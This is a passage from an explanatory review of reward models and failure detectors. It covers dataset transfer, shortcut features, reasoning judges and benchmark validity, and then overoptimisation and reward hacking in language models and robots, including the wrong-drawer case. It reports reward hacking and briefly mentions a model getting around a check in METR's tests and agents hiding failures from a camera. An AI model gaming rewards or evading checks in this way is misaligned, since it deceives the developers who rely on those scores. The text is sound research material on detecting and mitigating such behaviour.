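| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

Some datasets are harder to predict than others, so scores are best compared within a column. On Anthropic Helpful, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% and the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 72.6%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model trained on HelpSteer3 beat guessing by about half as much.

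For harmlessness, the average gap was only about 2 points. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the harmlessness datasets, Llama models trained on the other two scored 92.6% and 96.5%, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%. The best training data for a reward model therefore do not always come from the setting where a developer will use it.

(The size of the random variation in these results is uncertain. Le and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, but about 40% of them are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which would be very unlikely for independent measurements.)

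The main subject of the study is weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data that a larger model learns from. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues trained a small reward model on half of a dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained a larger reward model on those labels. These are the accuracies, in percent, of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3:

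| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Large student, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Large student, teacher's labels, with ANCHOR | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large model, dataset's own labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on new HelpSteer3 comparisons, but on Anthropic Helpful it was only a few points better than guessing.

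Le and colleagues suggest that training on one dataset replaces general features from pretraining with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalises the student for moving too far from its pretrained state. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and compares the two models' hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token. For an answer with *T* tokens and hidden states of length *d*, the distance is

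*D* = (1 / *Td*) Σ |**h**<sub>*t*</sub> − **h**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>frozen</sup>|²,

where **h**<sub>*t*</sub> is the student's final-layer state at token *t*. The loss for a pair of answers is the usual preference loss plus λ times the sum of their two distances. A large λ keeps the student close to its pretrained state but makes it harder to learn the preferences. The researchers chose λ = 0.0001 using HelpSteer3 and kept it for every other experiment.

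ANCHOR removed most of the loss caused by the teacher's labels, but not the larger loss caused by changing datasets. Over 24 transfers with two families of models, the ordinary student was on average 6.4 points less accurate than a model trained on the target dataset's own labels, and the student trained with ANCHOR was 5.5 points less accurate. A large model trained on the source dataset's own labels was 5.2 points behind. Le and colleagues tested ANCHOR only on students that learned from a teacher, so it isn't clear whether it would reduce the 5.2-point gap.

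The evidence for their explanation is indirect. ANCHOR kept the hidden states closer to those of the pretrained model, and a simple classifier could predict preferences better from them. But the students that stayed closest to the pretrained model were not the most accurate. Another method, which penalises changes to the network's weights instead of its hidden states, transferred better to UltraFeedback and worse to Anthropic Helpful. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its small teacher's 59.4%.

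The datasets also differ in their requests, answers and annotators, and Le and colleagues did not vary these separately or ask one dataset's annotators to label another's pairs. Some of the 5.2 points may therefore come from differences in the annotators' standards, and no training method could remove that part without information about the new annotators.

In this study, each teacher labelled data from the dataset it had learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, examined teachers that label unfamiliar data. The researchers distorted photographs in 19 ways, and for 11 of these, an image classifier trained on the teacher's labels did worse than the teacher. Their remedy is to train several teachers and learn how much weight to give each one.

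### Length and formatting as shortcuts

Answer length is an easy feature to learn, but its relationship to preference varies between datasets. In Le and colleagues' helpfulness datasets, the preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs. In the harmlessness datasets, it was longer in only 34% to 43%, perhaps because a short refusal is often the safer answer. A reward model that learned "longer is better" from the helpfulness data would do worse than guessing on the harmlessness data.

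*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many preferred answers are detailed or polite, training with the usual comparison loss may make the reward model give these qualities more weight for every request, even where they are irrelevant.

Simple features can also improve results on familiar data. Oprea and Bâra gave reward models four extra measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how similar it was to the request. On Anthropic's comparisons, this raised ROC-AUC from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. ROC-AUC measures how well the scores separate preferred from rejected answers, and guessing gives 0.5. This improvement doesn't show that the features would help on other datasets, and the reversal in the effect of length is a reason for caution.

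As an example of how a shortcut causes errors, suppose the question is when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. Answer A consists only of the correct time, 16:25. Answer B has a heading, numbered steps and a conclusion in bold, but an addition error makes its answer 16:15. A reward model has learned to give 1.5 points for a correct answer and 1.8 points for a long, formatted one. The scores then depend on which answer has the formatting:

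| Formatting | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | 3.3 | 0 | Correct |
| Neither answer | 1.5 | 0 | Correct |
| Only the wrong answer | 1.5 | 1.8 | Wrong |

Suppose a reward model prefers the better-formatted answer and uses correctness only to break ties. If the correct answer is at least as well formatted in 95% of test pairs, the model is 95% accurate, but it still prefers a wrong answer whenever that answer is better formatted.

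RM-Bench, a benchmark of about 4,000 pairs, measures this weakness by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers separately. The answer with the more elaborate style is correct in easy pairs and incorrect in hard pairs. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons about general requests, maths, code and safety. The model was right on 86.7% of easy pairs, 78.7% of pairs with matching styles and 61.6% of hard pairs.

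The researchers had already tried to remove shortcuts from the training data. They trained small networks on simple measurements of the text, such as those used to study readability, and discarded the 40% of examples that these networks predicted best. Even with this filter, the style of the answers changed the reward model's accuracy by 25 points.

### Do models that reason before judging transfer better?

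As with the judges of creative writing, some reward models output only a score, while others write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Reasoning could help on unfamiliar requests because the model can work out a solution and compare it with the answers, instead of relying on shortcuts.

Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same pretrained model and training data. They measured how well each ranked new examples from the training datasets with Kendall's τ. The other columns show accuracy in percent on RM-Bench and PPE Correctness, a benchmark of questions whose answers can be checked:

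| Reward model | Familiar datasets (τ) | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RM-Bench, average | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.67 | 86.7 | 61.6 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Reasoning, before reward training | 0.50 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Reasoning, after reward training | 0.59 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Reasoning followed by a learned score | 0.71 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

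The score-only model did better than the trained reasoning model on familiar datasets but worse on RM-Bench. Nearly nine-tenths of the reasoning model's lead on RM-Bench came from maths, where it scored 90.9% against the score-only model's 71.1%. It led by 3 points or less on chat and code, and was slightly behind on safety. On PPE Correctness, the reasoning model was better at judging maths but worse at judging code and instruction-following. Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly when the judge can solve the problem itself.

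Some of the reasoning model's advantage also existed before reward training. The pretrained model, prompted only to reason and score the answers, beat the score-only model on both benchmarks. Reward training then lowered the reasoning model's accuracy on PPE Correctness by 3 points. Similarly, specialised robot failure detectors scored lower on FailBench than the general-purpose models they came from.

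The best results came from LatentRM, which combines the approaches. One network writes an analysis, and a second reads it and outputs a score. Training rewards the first network for analyses that help the second predict the human ranking. The comparison is limited because Lee and colleagues trained each model only once. The score-only model also saw one answer at a time while the others saw all the answers together, so some of the gain may come from seeing the alternatives.

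An earlier comparison by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek also had mixed results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a model to write its own principles for judging a request, criticise each answer and give it a score from 1 to 10. Training first used examples in which the scores matched the labels, then reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise. The researchers built a score-only model from the same 27-billion-parameter base and compatible data:

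| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Reasoning, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning, sum of 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Reasoning, sum of the best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one judgement, the reasoning model was only about a point better on average. It did much better on RMB, which covers 49 kinds of everyday request, but worse on both parts of PPE. Its main advantage was that more judgements could improve the result, because it can write different principles each time. A score-only model normally gives the same answer the same score, so running it again adds nothing. The last row also depends on a score-only model, which selected the 16 judgements most likely to be correct.

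Liu and colleagues found that longer reasoning was not enough by itself. On 300 RewardBench examples, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length about problems such as maths, did worse than a smaller model that had learned to write principles and critiques.

In other comparisons, neither type is consistently better. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that reasoning reward models improved robustness but did not consistently beat score-only ones, and that a small reasoning model did worse than even the weaker score-only models. In Zhou and Li's test of requests with different preferences, the best 8-billion-parameter score-only model reached 70%. A general-purpose model of similar size reached between 44% and 67%, depending on how the researchers obtained its judgements. *RightDiff* (2026) notes that score-only models also need little compute, which matters when training requires millions of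 judgements.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score, hoping that a more accurate one will produce a better language model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark and tested whether this is true. Most of its 1,865 requests come with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy on them. About 70% of the requests came from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks.

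Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. RewardBench 2 tests factual accuracy, following precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. A sixth part, called Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring one correct colour to another.

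A score-only model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average in the main results, 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Gemini was better at maths (89.8% against 77.6%) but worse at recognising off-topic answers (80.5% against 98.4%), so the best choice depends on the task.

Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers that a language model had written to each question in several standard tests. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose, so the benchmark was a good guide for this use.

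Benchmark accuracy was a much weaker guide to training. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% all raised the average to about 60.

A mismatch between the reward model and the language model mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the two had learned from different requests, or when the reward model came from a different version of the base model. In the second case, both models descended from Llama 3.1 8B, but different developers had trained them further. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores then produced little or no improvement.

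Other evidence also shows that accuracy on one set of comparisons can be misleading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. *Think Twice* reported a score-only model that reached 95.1% on RewardBench but only 70.9% on RM-Bench. Lee and colleagues' score-only reward model ranked familiar answers better than their reasoning model did, yet it seemed to produce a worse language model. Another AI model judged the language models' answers, with a correction for length. The language model trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the score-only model, 51.5% against the one trained with the reasoning model, and 56.9% against the untrained model. Its higher win rate against the score-only version than against the untrained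 model suggests that training with the score-only model made the answers slightly worse.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan to use reinforcement learning to copy the training method of the highest-scoring reward model and apply it to the language model they are going to train, rather than simply downloading the reward model.

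## What happens when an agent is trained against an imperfect detector?

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts at a task and 200 of them succeed. A developer wants to train a new policy to imitate only the successes, and selects them with a detector that correctly classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. (The best detector on FailBench had an average balanced accuracy of 77%.) The detector passes 154 of the 200 successes, but also 184 of the 800 failures. More than half of the 338 selected attempts are therefore failures, and the detector's precision is 46%.

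If the new policy exactly reproduces the selected attempts' mix of successes and failures, its success rate still rises from 20% to 46%. The developer could then collect 1,000 attempts from the new policy and filter again, but whether this helps depends on which failures the detector passes.

If the detector's errors are random, it passes any failure 23% of the time. Its errors could also be systematic. For example, it might pass every attempt in which the robot moves the wrong object, and reject every other failure. If 184 of the original 800 failures are of this kind, a test on the original attempts gives the same error rates in both cases. Repeated filtering then has opposite effects:

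| Rounds of filtering and imitation | Success rate, random errors | Success rate, systematic errors | Attempts passed, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 90% |
| 2 | 74% | 39% | 91% |
| 3 | 90% | 33% | 92% |

When the detector's errors are systematic, the first round removes every failure that the detector can recognise. Later rounds remove no more failures but still remove 23% of the successes, so the data get worse. A developer who looks only at the share of attempts passed would see steady improvement.

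Real detectors probably fall between these two cases. In *VLAW*, two rounds of filtering nearly doubled a robot's success rate, so the detector's remaining errors can't have been this damaging.

### Why reinforcement learning is harsher

A single round of filtering selects from attempts that the policy made without influence from the detector. In reinforcement learning, each update shifts the policy's attempts towards whatever the detector scores highly, and exploration can produce behaviour that the original policy never showed. Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward model must be more accurate the more strongly a policy is optimised against it.

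A standard formula shows how strong this effect can be. Many training algorithms limit how far a policy can move from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(τ) is the probability of attempt τ under the starting policy and π(τ) its probability under the new one, then

KL = Σ π(τ) ln[π(τ)/π₀(τ)].

The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If training maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, the best policy is

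π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e<sup>*r*(τ)/λ</sup>,

where *r*(τ) is the reward. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is a failure that the detector wrongly scores at 1, and all other attempts score 0.5. These failures rise to 0.3% of attempts with λ = 0.5, 13% with λ = 0.1, and 96% with λ = 0.05. A kind of failure that an ordinary test would probably miss can therefore become the agent's main behaviour.

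Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly without achieving what the developer intended. An agent can learn it without knowing anything about the detector, because training only has to make high-scoring attempts more common.

### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true performance changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of language-model answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

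They tried two methods of optimisation, which were reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-*n* selection. Choosing the best of *n* answers gives a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* = √KL as the distance from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With both methods, the gold reward rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. Best-of-*n* has lost all its gain by twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning by about 2.7 times its own.

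Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted new results for values up to 60,000.

Random errors alone would not normally make the true reward fall. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of any increase in the score is real on average, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length. The filtering example shows the same difference between random and systematic errors.

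Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to better results and less overoptimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These curves measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so an answer that both models score too highly counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward, which theirs could not. Newer models can find ways around a check, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

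*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation.

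Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a prompt makes a share *p* of these answers relevant, then *M* comparisons and a KL limit of *K* allow an average gain of at most

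σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

When ln *M* is smaller than *K*, a looser KL limit can't raise this maximum. More data raises it slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln *M*) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this over the same range of *M*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain followed √(ln *M*) closely, with an *R*² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth was clearly much slower than √*M*. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

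### Does a more accurate detector produce a better robot?

*RoboReward* tested how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained with it, using three simulated robot tasks. It fine-tuned a vision-language model to grade attempts from 1 to 5, saving versions at different stages. It then trained a robot policy with each version, and with the original model, as the reward. Policies tended to succeed more often when their reward model graded held-out attempts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.83.

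This correlation is stronger than the one RewardBench 2 found for language models, where reward models with very different benchmark scores gave similar results after training. One possible reason is that the robot experiment compared untrained, partly trained and fully trained versions of one model, which probably differed a lot in accuracy. It also tested their grades on the same tasks the policy later learned. The correlation is therefore less useful for choosing between several good detectors for a new task.

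The developers also compared three kinds of learned reward: a yes-or-no verdict, a continuous progress score and a progress grade from 1 to 5. Policies trained with either progress reward learned almost as quickly as policies trained with the simulator's correct yes-or-no verdict. Policies trained with the learned yes-or-no verdict did much worse. Since the correct verdict worked well, the lack of partial credit can't be the main problem. Errors probably do more harm in a yes-or-no reward. A detector that mistakes a near miss for a success gives it full reward, while a small error in a progress grade changes the reward by only one level.

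Finally, the developers trained a real robot arm on two tasks that RoboReward-8B had not seen, using 6,000 steps of experience for each reward. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human labels | 75% | 90% |

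An imperfect detector can be very useful as a reward. RoboReward-8B's advantage over Gemini on the monkey task is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between it and human labels on the drawer task is only two trials. The human labels were also yes-or-no, while the models gave grades, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

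The success rate alone can hide reward hacking. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task. They compared learned rewards with a correct reward that read the middle drawer's position from the simulator, then tested some of the policies on a real robot:

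| Reward in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Correct reward | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other drawers reset | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

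Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10 points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 11. RoboReward-8B had a similar effect. A table of success rates, like the one from RoboReward's own robot trial, would not show the increase in wrong-drawer openings. On the real robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 14 points higher with Robometer than with the correct reward, give or take about 10 points.

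Robometer had also looked accurate before training. It scored a random success by the starting policy higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

The average scores explain why both outcomes became more common. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. Putting these averages into the formula for the best policy, with λ = 0.5, changes the mix like this:

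| Outcome | Starting policy | Formula | After training with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 47% | 48% |

A different λ would change the size of the shift, but because successes and wrong-drawer attempts score almost the same, no reasonable value would make one much more common without the other. Training makes wrong-drawer attempts more common whenever Robometer scores them well above the robot's usual failures, even if it doesn't score them above successes.

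Stronger optimisation can also make success fall. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a selector to choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy, each of which produced different movements. In both runs that used Robometer and the GRPO algorithm, the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs, which mostly led the policy to open the wrong drawer, and success declined. This resembles the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves.

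The researchers turned the explanation into a check that a developer can make before training:

1. Run the starting policy, for 120 to 512 attempts in their experiments.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

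If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. This check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. For example, they predicted which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they disappeared. The check has been tested on only two simulated tasks, and it requires the developer to know which kind of failure to look for.

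The last row of the drawer table shows the results of a fix. After each simulated attempt, a program moved every object not mentioned in the instruction back to its original position, re-rendered the images and gave them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earned no extra reward, and the policy did about as well as with the correct reward. The fix needs no new labels, but it requires a simulator that can reset individual objects.

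Simpler repairs failed. Withholding reward whenever another object moved also denied it to successful attempts, because the robot often nudged the other drawers while opening the right one.

### Unsafe behaviour that scores well

A robot can also complete the requested action in a way that people would reject. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three reward models on videos from RoboArena, where people had scored each attempt. On simple tasks, such as moving an object, the models agreed with people on which of two attempts was better 72% to 77% of the time. On tasks that involved using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

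These figures show that the models ranked attempts poorly. The evidence that they also tended to score bad behaviour too highly comes only from individual videos. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave it high scores. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate, and two of the models kept raising their scores as it poured. Tian and colleagues did not train any policy with these models, so they did not measure how much training would reinforce such behaviour.

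The researchers attribute the errors to a shortage of real failures in the training data. To test this, they showed one of the models, which uses GPT-5, examples of bad behaviour before it scored new attempts. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt improved it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the improvement might be smaller on tasks without recorded failures.

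### Fresh labels on the agent's behaviour

In the filtering example, all of the policy's failures after the first round were wrong-object attempts. If people labelled 100 of the policy's attempts, they would find about 54 wrong-object attempts, all of which the detector had passed. New labels address the cause of the problem because they cover the behaviour that training has made common.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of dividing training into *k* equal rounds and training a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by β*d* ln *k*. The gain is about 1.1β*d* for three rounds and 2.3β*d* for ten, so each extra round helps less.

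*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, but it left less room for improvement.

Labels also helped in the drawer task, where Luo and colleagues trained a task-specific detector on correct outcome labels from the simulator. Using it as the reward raised success without increasing wrong-drawer failures. But Tien and colleagues found in a preliminary test that adding the policy's latest attempts to the training data isn't always enough.

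The main drawback is the amount of labelling. One of Luo and colleagues' training runs produced 5,040 attempts, and if people had to label all of them, there would be little point in having a learned reward. Labelling only a sample from each stage would take less work. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues derived doesn't directly apply to such samples, because they assume that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about the answers' rewards.

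### Limits on how far the policy moves

A KL penalty or an early stop keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the detector's training data. This can prevent the worst overoptimisation, but it doesn't improve the detector. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier. At any distance from the starting policy, gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

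Limiting KL divergence also helped little in the drawer task. Wrong-drawer failures increased with KL divergence at every stage Luo and colleagues checked, so gentler training only slowed the increase. In principle, the change in outcomes they measured requires a KL divergence of only about 0.1. Choosing the better of two attempts already gives 0.19, so even a tight limit could allow the same change.

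A developer also has to know when to stop training. The detector's score doesn't show this, because it keeps rising after true performance has begun to fall. Independent labels on a sample of attempts can reveal the peak, but only if they record the relevant behaviour. In the drawer task, success was still rising while the robot learned to open the wrong drawer, so a developer who checked only for success would have continued training.

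### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models score a bad answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and a good one at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The bad answer has a higher average but a lower minimum, so an agent trained on the minimum would learn to produce the good one.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced this approach for language models. The reward can be the lowest score from any of the reward models, or it can include a penalty for disagreement between them (*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, 2025). According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the experiments showed that such cautious scoring can greatly reduce overoptimisation, particularly when the labels are noisy.

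Ensembles work less well against errors that the models share. If all three models had scored the bad answer above 0.8, taking the minimum would have favoured it too. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking.

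The drawer experiments suggest that robotic reward models share errors too. Robometer and RoboReward-8B come from different developers and use different training methods, yet both made the robot open the wrong drawer more often. Luo and colleagues did not test an ensemble of the two, but it would probably have had the same weakness.

### Abstention

A detector could also return no verdict when its confidence is low, so that a person can judge the attempt or the developer can leave it out of training. This would be most useful when the video doesn't show the result, for example because the robot's arm hides the cup. The detectors that Liang and colleagues tested could not reliably do this, although their survey mentions one model, ProgressLM, that can return "unanswerable".

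The developer also has to decide how much reward to give an attempt when the detector gives no answer. If the reward is higher than for a failure, the agent may learn to hide its failures from the camera. If the reward is the same as for a failure, the agent has a reason to keep the result visible, but it loses the reward for any success that the camera missed.

Abstention also requires a way to identify the detector's likely errors. Tian and colleagues argue that a developer can't calibrate how often a detector passes failures if the available data contain only successes. Even when failures are available, likely errors can be hard to identify. In the drawer task, Robometer's scores averaged 0.61 for the wrong drawer and 0.64 for the right one, so a rule that withheld judgement on most wrong-drawer attempts would also have withheld it on many successes.
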